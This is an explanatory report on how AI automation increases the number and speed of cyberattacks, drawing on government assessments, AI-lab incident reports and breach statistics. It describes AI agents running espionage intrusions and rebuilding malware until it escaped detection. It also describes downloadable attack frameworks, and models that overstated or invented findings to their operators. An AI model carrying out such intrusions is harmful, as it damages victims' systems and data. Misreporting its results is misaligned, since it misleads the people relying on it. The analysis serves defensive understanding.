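# How AI automation raises the number and speed of cyberattacks

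## How can AI raise the number and speed of cyberattacks?

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, damage or steal from a computer system without its owner's consent. Criminals mostly attack for money, and states for espionage or sabotage. Attackers have always used software, but a person still had to pick the target, find a way in, look around the network and decide what to take. AI models can now do much of that work. AI agents, which are models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human direction, can carry out several stages of an attack in a row.

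Security specialists describe an intrusion as an attack chain, or kill chain. It starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker gathers information about possible targets and their weak points. The attacker then gains first access, often by phishing, which means sending a message that deceives someone into giving up a password or running harmful software. The other common way in is an exploit, which is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability, a flaw in a system. A vulnerability with no fix yet is a zero-day. Once the vendor publishes a patch, a software update that removes the flaw, it becomes a known vulnerability, but attackers can still use it against machines without the patch. From the first machine, the attacker moves to others in the network (lateral movement), and finally steals data or does damage.

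Here, volume means the number of attempted attacks, or of targets, in a given period. Tempo means how quickly one attack moves from step to step, for example from first access to theft. Sophistication means the technical difficulty or novelty of an attack. A gang that sends the same fake invoice to ten times as many companies has raised only its volume. If it gets from a stolen password to a company's files in an hour instead of a week, it has raised its tempo, though the attack may still be unsophisticated.

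### The claim and who makes it

In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, judged it almost certain that, within two years, AI would make cyberattacks more numerous and more damaging. In that assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, it expected this to come from better versions of existing techniques and assumed no breakthrough in transformative AI in that period. In May 2025, the agency extended its judgment in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, again expecting more intrusions through familiar methods rather than new kinds of attack. It also thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 because skilled people would still need to be involved.

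The agency's position on volume has barely changed since. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its 2026 annual review, says AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but unlikely to change their goals. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that at the review's launch, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible surge in incidents. He said this would be because attackers can find and exploit long-tolerated flaws at a new scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

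AI companies make a related claim but put more weight on autonomy. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), it warned that autonomous capabilities "could enable attacks at unprecedented scale and speed". It reasoned that an attack that needs a human operator is limited by that operator's skill and time, while an autonomous system could work around the clock on many targets at once.

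Each member company has published a framework with thresholds, which are levels of capability or harm that trigger extra safeguards. Only some of these thresholds concern scale. As of January 2026, a model reached OpenAI's "High" level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. One of Meta's thresholds concerns widespread economic damage through scaled-up fraud and scams. Amazon instead considers whether a model would let a moderately skilled person find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Microsoft's upper levels also depend largely on what a model adds to the abilities of a person with a given level of skill.

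This matters because of how the companies count uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Suppose a model lets 10,000 novices each pull off one extra small fraud a year. An evaluator who tests one novice at a time may well see nothing alarming, because none of them has become a dangerous hacker, yet there are 10,000 more frauds. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to treat this cumulative uplift compared with uplift that lets a single actor mount one very large attack. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that many thresholds rest on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with only weak ties to evidence about real attacks. They want numerical thresholds. That seems right for claims about volume, because "significant uplift" is hard to add up across a population.

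### What a person did and what a model now does

A shortage of skilled labor and working exploits used to limit attackers. AI makes both easier to get, but not equally at every step of an attack. In 2024 the NCSC rated how much it expected AI to help attackers over the next two years, on a four-point scale from minimal to significant. It rated each stage of an attack separately for different kinds of attackers, from novices to the most capable states. The ratings record where informed people expected automation to have an effect first.

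Reconnaissance used to require a trained person to read company websites and staff profiles, look over lists of internet-facing machines, and judge which were worth attacking. A model can read all of this for thousands of organizations and rank them. The NCSC expected AI to help states and organized criminals moderately with this work, and to help novices somewhat more because they had the most to learn. It also expected searches for vulnerable devices to become quicker and more precise. That directly affects the number of attacks, since an attacker who can easily find every exposed machine no longer has to choose a few likely victims.

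Phishing attackers used to have to choose between sending one crude message to a million people and spending an hour or more researching one person to write something that person would believe. A model can do the research and writing for each recipient, in any language, without the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to give phishing messages away. The NCSC gave its highest rating, significant uplift, only to novices at this step.

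In 2024, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues tested AI-written phishing emails by dividing 101 participants into four groups and counting how many clicked the link they were sent. Generic phishing messages drew clicks from 12% of recipients, messages by human experts from 54%, fully automated AI messages from 54%, and AI messages edited by a person from 56%. The automated tool also researched each target, and its findings were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error around 54% is roughly plus or minus 20 percentage points, so the trial cannot show whether the AI or the experts did better. It does show that personalized messages drew far more clicks than generic ones, and that AI could produce effective personalized messages without human work. The study used 2024 models, so its result is best treated as a lower bound on what AI can do now.

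Click rates also vary a lot with the audience. In a 2025 trial by Heiding and Simon Lermen, about 11% of 108 older volunteers fell for AI-written messages, so the 54% rate should not be applied to the general public. The attacker still has to get something usable out of a click before it becomes an intrusion.

For known vulnerabilities, the scarce skill was turning a published fix into a working exploit. A specialist studied the patch, worked out which flaw it removed, and wrote and tested code to attack machines that still had it. Models now do parts of this very fast. Digital Today reported a result from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished one reverse-engineering task (working out how a program functions without its source code) in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. AISI thought a human expert might need about 12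 hours, roughly 70 times as long.

Exploits also affect the number of attacks differently from phishing messages, because an exploit takes a lot of work to write but almost none to reuse. Each new one works on every unpatched machine of its kind. In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to give organized criminals only minimal help with tools such as malware and exploits. By May 2025 it thought AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development would probably be the most significant development, and it was almost certain that AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. It added that the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days.

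AI can speed up the sorting of stolen data. A thief who copies a million documents still has to find the contracts, passwords or medical records that make them valuable. In the past that took analysts weeks, or nobody did it. A model can summarize and rank the files as they arrive. The NCSC expected AI to improve this stage equally for every class of attacker, which it did not expect for any other stage. It also expected a feedback loop in which attackers would use stolen data to improve their own AI systems, making later operations faster and more precise.

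Lateral movement was hard to automate. In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to give skilled attackers minimal uplift in this step and novices none. A human operator still had to improvise inside the victim's network, so automating phishing could not remove the need for a human in an intrusion.

### The arithmetic of operator hours

By doing part of the work, AI can let one person carry out more intrusions. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an intrusion takes 40 hours of an operator's time. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year can then carry out 50 intrusions. If AI does 85% of the work, each intrusion takes the operator 6 hours, and the same person can carry out about 333 a year.

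If *a* is the share of work hours that is automated, the volume of attacks grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). The remaining human work limits this gain, however fast or cheap the machine is.

| Share of hours automated | Operator hours left per intrusion | Intrusions per person per year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 50 | 1× |
| 50% | 20 | 100 | 2× |
| 85% | 6 | 333 | 6.7× |
| 95% | 2 | 1,000 | 20× |
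| 99% | 0.4 | 5,000 | 100× |

The last few percentage points of automation increase the number of attacks far more than the first fifty. Automating half the work lets the same number of people carry out twice as many attacks, while going from 95% to 99% multiplies the number by five. This is why much of the debate is about full automation, even among people who agree that partial automation already exists.

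Jackson and colleagues support the 85% figure with Anthropic's finding that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical operations in a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in 2025. But that finding measures the share of operations, not the share of the operator's hours. If the remaining tenth includes the hard decisions, it may take up half of the operator's week, and the gain is then only twofold. The formula also counts attempts rather than successes. If attacks run mostly by AI succeed half as often as those a person runs by hand, 333 attempts produce about as many successes as 167 would have before.

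Tempo depends on *s*, the number of times faster the machine does its part than a person would. One intrusion in the example lasts 6 + 34/*s* hours, leaving out any waiting. If the machine is no faster than a person (*s* = 1), an intrusion still takes 40 hours. The operator can nonetheless manage 333 a year, because several run at once, at different stages, and each needs only occasional attention. Volume therefore rises nearly sevenfold with no change in tempo. If the machine is ten times faster, an intrusion takes 9.4 hours, so tempo also rises about fourfold. An intrusion can't take less than 6 hours, however fast the machine is, because the operator's part still takes that long.

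Running attacks in parallel increases their number, but each attack gets faster only if its steps take less time or it pauses less often for a human. Running many at once can even slow each one down, because attacks that need a decision have to wait for the same operator, sometimes until morning.

AI can also increase the number of operators, and total attack volume is that number multiplied by attacks per operator. The NCSC expected skilled criminals to sell AI-enabled tools as a service, which would bring in novices, hackers for hire and politically motivated hackers from a low base. Each may gain only modestly, but their attacks still add to the total.

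### The price of machine work

Automation raises the number of attacks only if the AI's share of the work is cheap. The best public figures so far come from AISI's tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

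The institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models tested in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

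At $168 a run, the model's share of the work in the worked example's 333 intrusions would cost about $56,000 a year, or roughly $5 for each hour of skilled labor it replaces. The comparison is loose, since a run on the range and an average criminal intrusion are different jobs, but the order of magnitude is still informative. At that price, money would hardly limit a criminal group, let alone a state. Ten copies of the model would break into ten such networks in the same 15.4 hours that one copy takes to break into one, at ten times the cost.

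The conditions of the test favored the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public can do with them. A setup error also gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended. Nobody was defending the network, and an alert security team might have shut out a model that needed 15 hours, or forced it to move more slowly and at greater expense.

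Safeguards protect only models that stay on their developers' servers, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months on AISI's cyber tests, and the institute has since measured a narrower gap. Even if the gap were still 6 to 10 months, open models with comparable skill would appear during 2027. AISI declined to predict whether they would match the most recent jumps in skill.

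This weakens the NCSC's 2025 forecast that full automation was unlikely, but doesn't quite refute it. On the scale that British intelligence assessors use, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35%, so the agency never ruled it out. The agency's stated reason was that skilled people would have to stay in the loop. That reason no longer holds for an undefended network built to good standards, a year before the forecast runs out. Whether attackers will run such operations against live defenders by then is still unknown. The agency has since changed its view of the technology. It responded to the test the same day with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, and KBY Technologies, in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, quotes it as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

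### Limits that automation may leave in place

Earlier research on the economics of cybercrime gives some reason to doubt that ten times as many intrusions would mean ten times the losses, because a criminal who breaks in still has to make money from it. In a 2011 paper, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, then both at Microsoft Research, asked why most internet users escape harm each year although their security is so poor. They argued that an attacker who works at scale needs to profit on average across all targets, including those where the attack fails. For example, knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts would bring in.

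AI can raise the number of cyberattacks by bringing the cost of researching each target close to zero. A model can read a person's public profiles for cents, so some attacks that used to lose money on average should now be profitable. The people most exposed are those whose main defense was that they were not worth an hour of an attacker's time.

Another of Florêncio and Herley's arguments, from a 2012 paper on password theft, has held up better. They argued that theft from bank accounts is limited by the supply of "mules" rather than of stolen passwords. Banks can reverse a fraudulent transfer, so a thief needs mules to receive the money in their own accounts and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. Mules are hard to recruit and can soon no longer be used. A gang with enough of them to empty 80 accounts a year gains nothing from breaking into 333, unless it can sell access to the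 rest, and the buyers would also be short of mules.

How much this limit still constrains attackers depends on the crime. Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, take cryptocurrency, so they can collect payment without mules. They still have to negotiate, launder the money, and find victims who are able and willing to pay. A model can probably handle much of the negotiation, but it cannot give a small firm the money to pay. The limit hardly applies to espionage, because a state does not need to turn stolen documents into money. It needs someone to read them, which models already do well.

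## What have investigators caught attackers doing with AI?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organizations' networks. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002, judged that the Chinese state sponsored it, and spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), this was probably the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention.

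The group attacked roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of breaches. If that means about five, the attackers got into about one in six of their targets.

A human operator entered a target, and software that the group had built around Claude split the job into small tasks for separate copies of the model. These copies mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they found. The software kept a record for each target, so it could work on several at once and resume after a break of days. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second. (Anthropic first reported thousands per second but soon corrected this.) The tools were mostly open-source programs that security testers use, and the group's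 own work went into connecting them to Claude.

People kept a few decisions for themselves. They approved the step from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final choice of what to steal. The trade publication MSSP Alert reported four to six of these decisions per hacking attempt.

The estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work comes from this campaign. Two examples in Anthropic's report are a better guide to how much time operators spent. In one, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw, write an exploit and get in, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes. Together, the two jobs took 7 to 30 minutes of human attention, so one operator could fit at least 16 such pairs into an eight-hour day.

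The examples don't include the time spent building the software, choosing the targets and checking Claude's results. The results needed checking because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The dispute over the evidence

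Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. The company had published no indicators of compromise, which are the internet addresses, file signatures and similar traces that other defenders use to check whether the same group has attacked them. Without these, outsiders could not test the 80 to 90% figure or the attribution to China. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica it was hard to believe that attackers could get so much out of models that gave everyone else refusals, flattery and hallucinations. Other critics pointed to the low success rate, or compared Claude to older hacking toolkits that had saved attackers time without making them much more dangerous.

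The objection about evidence still applies to GTG-1002. Anthropic listed indicators for several cases in its next large report, but those do not help anyone check GTG-1002. Tentler's doubt is less convincing now, because Google, the FBI and the security company CrowdStrike have since described attackers who hand long stretches of an intrusion to AI agents.

### Faster, wider and deeper

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company said that by then the GTG-1002 way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The report describes how AI helps attackers in terms of speed (roughly tempo), scale (roughly volume) and depth, which seems to mean how much of each victim's systems the attacker reaches. Its figures describe individual cases and do not compare the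 same attacker with and without AI.

The clearest figures on speed come from cases involving suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, the digital passes that keep a user logged in, from over 40 corporate customers' accounts in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work. In another case, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

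The 2,100 tokens came from a session store, where a provider keeps many of them together, so they do not represent 2,100 separate break-ins. An attacker can take this many in one successful intrusion when a machine does the copying and sorting.

After finding a way into one AI company, a Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, used similar techniques against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, with small adjustments for each. GTG-1002, which had state backing, had gone after about the same number of targets. GTG-50020 wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to get it failed.

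Another group, which Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage, automated the upkeep of its malware. AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's programs. When a product detected one, the agents modified and rebuilt the program until it escaped detection, then prepared it for use again. People stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Writing new malware after each detection used to take such a group time, so automatic rebuilding lets it work faster both during attacks and between them.

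A lone French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause, had the highest success rate among the attackers for whom Anthropic reports both targets and break-ins. The hacktivist tracked 42 targets connected with European politics and broke into at least 14, or one in three. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen keys to AI services, so other people paid for the computing. The hacktivist also built a search engine containing tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen personal data, which let anyone search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

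Google reported a similar change in the same month. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a case from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026). An attacker, probably a criminal after money, broke into an organization's cloud systems and built a framework there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. AI agents used the framework to scan for and collect thousands of login credentials. They fixed their own errors and changed internet addresses without an operator, and their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours in total. Building the tools for a mass theft would once have been a separate project.

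### Attack software that anyone can download

GTG-1002 had to build its own framework, but later attackers could download one. Anthropic found GTG-50020 and the hacktivist using public frameworks such as PentAGI, which link a model to hacking tools and guide it through the steps of an attack. By the autumn of 2026, the most notorious was Artex, which a Chinese security engineer had released on the code-sharing site GitHub in August.

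The FBI issued an alert about Artex on November 13. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) quotes the bureau as saying some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also said the tool let people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. The developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with Artex and eventually took it off GitHub, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition stayed available.

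CrowdStrike had already described one skilled group's use of Artex. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that the group, which is linked to China, used it against more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries within 11 days in October. That is about 18 new targets a day, including organizations that were attacked but not breached. A human operator directed a hierarchy of agents, which shared what they learned, tried other approaches when blocked, and avoided machines with advanced security software.

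In one intrusion, the agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, for planning alone. They mainly used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which charged roughly 30 cents per million tokens in late 2025. At that price, the planning would have cost about $420, more than the runs on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network cost but trivial for a state-linked group.

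Removing the original did little to stop Artex from spreading. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 Artex control consoles exposed to the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. This count is a poor estimate of the number of attackers, because the researchers counted internet addresses, one person can use several, and some users may be legitimate testers or curious defenders. But it does show that demand continued after the takedown. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) names Artex and a second framework, CyberStrikeAI, as key tools in attackers' operations.

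In September, Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets, but on November 16 it published Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026). *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers used a system called exploit_agent. It adds that such tools are faster but less stealthy, and leave noticeable traces even when they succeed. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a framework that attacked already patched flaws with no human input.

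The British forecast was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. Full automation has arrived, but what Google found relied on known vulnerabilities, with little effort to avoid detection. That is hard to call advanced, so the forecast may still turn out to be right.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

The cases so far are exceptional, and Anthropic says the same of its own. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a June study by three Anthropic employees, covers something closer to ordinary misuse. It examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorts 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

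The study includes only some of the accounts Anthropic banned, those with enough detail to classify, so the sample is not random. It probably overrepresents people who did a lot compared with people who asked one suspicious question and left.

Most of the accounts were preparing attacks. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, nearly always malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means moving through a victim's network. This matches the earlier British expectation that AI would help least with lateral movement, and suggests that for most of the period GTG-1002 was far from typical.

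The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up three elements: the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. They didn't multiply the elements because one missing element would make the whole score zero, even for someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

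GTG-1002 had a risk score of 100, against an average of 46.8. It used 30 of the catalogued techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts, but its software linked them into one operation. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4. Their higher average may partly reflect the scoring method, because Anthropic says it gives such activities the highest risk weight.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are moving toward more dangerous uses of AI, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

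Changes in detection could explain much of the rise in the risky share. Suppose Anthropic caught 132 risky accounts and 268 low-risk ones in the first half, then caught 132 risky accounts again but only 104 low-risk ones, because investigators had learned to concentrate on serious cases. The risky share would rise from 33% to 56% with no increase in dangerous attackers.

Some other evidence suggests a real change. In the second half, looking up accounts inside a victim's network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These shifts are modest, but they are consistent with the cases from later in 2026, in which AI worked inside networks for hours.

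### Does "volume, not sophistication" still fit?

Much of the evidence supports the common view that AI increases the volume of cyberattacks but not their sophistication. Anthropic wrote in September that none of the operations it described depended on an entirely novel technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched machines and phishing, but the cost of the labor had fallen.

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a zero-day exploit that let an attacker get past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular system administration tool. Google said with high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and turn it into an exploit, but it did not think its own model, Gemini, was involved.

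The evidence for this came largely from the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, unusually thorough explanatory notes and an invented severity rating. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google also argues that the flaw was the kind of logic error that language models spot well and conventional scanning tools tend to miss.

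The zero-day exploit was also less powerful than it might sound, because the attacker still needed a valid username and password. Although the attack was relatively sophisticated, the criminals still planned to use it for mass exploitation, which Google may have prevented by finding the exploit first.

Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group, GTG-10007, that ran AI agents around the clock to search the software of network devices for flaws. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also confirmed in its own laboratory several unknown flaws in a major security product. The hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress to get into at least four sites. Anthropic's statement about novelty can still be true, because a new flaw is not a new technique, but under that standard an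 attack can count as familiar even when it exploits a previously unknown flaw.

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but its cases support only a weaker claim. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* highlights the undergraduates behind the exploit work, but the two students were hardly novices. Both were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job. The FBI's remark about minimal expertise is better evidence for Anthropic's conclusion, though it concerns what Artex makes possible and includes no success rate for beginners.

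Up to early 2026, most AI misuse increased the volume of attacks rather than their sophistication. AI now also lets a competent attacker use methods that would once have needed a team of specialists, and it makes some sophisticated components, especially zero-days, easy enough to produce in quantity. The best attackers may not have become much better, but more people can now do part of what they do.

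A person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious breaches in Anthropic's September report, so more autonomy does not always mean more harm.

### What company reports leave out

An AI company mainly sees what people do with its own models. Anthropic can see an attacker ask Claude for an exploit, but it may not learn what happened to the victim or what the attacker did with another company's model. The Artex campaign against 200 organizations ran mostly on DeepSeek. Google also suspects a China-linked group of running open-weight models inside hacked cloud systems, where no model provider can monitor the requests. Attackers who take such precautions are likely to be among the more capable, so the companies' reports may leave out the attackers who matter most.

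Google can see more than Anthropic because it owns Mandiant, which investigates breaches for victims. Some cases also have outside support. In July 2026, for instance, Microsoft described the same method of attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic later attributed to the Russian espionage group. But most of the numbers, including the 34 hours and the 30 AI companies, depend on one company's interpretation of its own records.

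The reports select the most notable cases and don't give the total number of serious attacks, so twenty striking operations could be a large share of them or a tiny one. We also can't tell from the reports what would have happened without AI. ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale before it used agents, and some of its biggest sweeps still rely on conventional software. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys with an existing open-source scanner.

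Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said in September that people should now assume every attacker uses AI in some way. If that is right, a separate count of "AI attacks" will soon be of little use, because it will include nearly all attacks. It would be more useful to compare the total number and speed of attacks before and after AI became widespread.

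## Have attacks become more numerous and faster?

Nobody counts all attempted cyberattacks. Public statistics count attacks that victims report, investigators examine or a security company's products detect, and they usually omit attacks that a spam filter or firewall stops. These totals measure the volume of attacks poorly, but they can show whether the AI-driven cases of 2025 and 2026 are part of a wider change.

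### Counts of attacks

The Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) from Verizon, an American telecommunications company, is in its 19th edition. The latest edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and combines records from many contributors. Passwork, which sells password management software, says it includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, the most in the report's history. Breaches may have increased that year, or contributors may just have shared more records.

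The DBIR is more useful for showing how attackers get in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% in the previous edition. Exploitation overtook stolen passwords and other credentials for the first time. But this share can rise even if exploitation doesn't increase, because other routes may become less common.

The NCSC counts the attacks on British organizations that it learns of. It rated 204 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). The total number of incidents the NCSC handled hardly changed, according to CPO Magazine's *“Nationally Significant” Cyber Incidents Are Now a Weekly Occurrence*, so the increase came from a larger share receiving that rating. The number of nationally significant incidents then fell to 80, according to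 *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). Attackers may have done less harm that year, victims may have defended themselves better, or officials may have rated incidents differently.

Horne, the agency's chief executive, has also spoken of more than 200 incidents in the year to May 2026 that affected critical infrastructure and the organizations supporting it, a figure given in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. This is consistent with the 80, because an attack can affect infrastructure without being nationally significant. None of these counts measures damage. Jaguar Land Rover put the direct cost of one attack in 2025 at about £196 million.

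The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has by far the largest data series, but much of it has little to do with breaking into computers. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, about 453,000 of the roughly one million complaints to IC3 in 2025 concerned fraud, which accounted for $17.7 billion of the nearly $21 billion in reported losses. IC3 lists only $435 million under data breaches. Complaints have also grown from a few thousand a month in the center's early days to a few thousand a day, so another year of growth is not surprising in itself.

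| What the series counts | Earlier year | Latest year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of attacks to the NCSC (years to August 2025 and 2026) | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
| Incidents that needed the NCSC's support (same years) | 429 | 337 | −21% |
| Nationally significant incidents (same years) | 204 | 80 | −61% |
| Complaints to the FBI (2024 and 2025) | 859,532 | 1,008,597 | +17% |
| Share of breaches in the DBIR that began with an exploit (2025 and 2026 editions) | 20% | 31% | +11 points |

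In the earlier worked example, automating 85% of the work let each attacker carry out almost seven times as many intrusions. Nothing in the table shows an increase that large. Either few attackers had automated so much by then, or most of the extra attempts failed and went unreported. The dates also matter, because the data come almost entirely from before the attack framework Artex was released in August 2026. Verizon's data end in October 2025, the FBI's in December 2025 and the NCSC's in August 2026.

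### How quickly attackers use a flaw

The figures on speed changed much more. Google's Mandiant bases its annual report on more than 500,000 hours spent investigating targeted attacks in 2025. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) gives Mandiant's estimate of the average time to exploit as minus seven days, meaning that attackers on average started using a flaw a week before its patch or public disclosure.

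The average can be negative because it includes zero-days. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws 30 days before the patches come out and five others 16 days after. The average is minus seven days, even though nobody took less than 16 days to exploit a flaw after its patch came out. The average would fall further if investigators just caught more zero-day attacks. The estimate is good evidence that defenders often have no time to patch, but it doesn't reliably show how fast attackers now exploit known flaws.

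Verizon said AI had cut the time to exploit newly disclosed flaws from months to hours in some cases, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). That is plausible given what models can do in tests, but "some cases" could be a handful, and we can't tell from this how quickly a typical attacker exploits a flaw.

### From first access to the rest of the network

CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the period between first access and lateral movement to another system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes, and the company says attackers were 65% faster than in 2024. That implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024, so breakout time fell by about 40%. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In another intrusion, attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns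 CrowdStrike* (2026).

Breakout time can be measured only for attackers who reach a second machine, so the average leaves out intruders whom defenders stop on the first. If defenders have become better at stopping slow intruders, the average will fall even if no attacker has sped up. This probably can't explain all of a 40% fall in a single year, but it could explain part of it.

Mandiant measures a different interval, the time from first access until one criminal group hands the victim over to another. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) attributes the change to specialization and closer collaboration among criminals, so the drop does not mean that hacking became a thousand times faster. One group gets in, for instance through malicious advertisements, and passes the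 access to a partner. Once two groups have a standing arrangement, an ordinary script can make the transfer without using AI or waiting for a buyer to respond.

However, intruders are staying in networks longer before someone detects them. Positive Technologies reports that the median for this "dwell time" rose from 11 to 14 days. Mandiant attributes the increase to espionage groups and malicious insiders seeking quiet, long-term access. A spy who can take over a network in an hour may still prefer to stay for four months, so attacks can start faster and still last longer overall.

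### How much of the change is due to AI?

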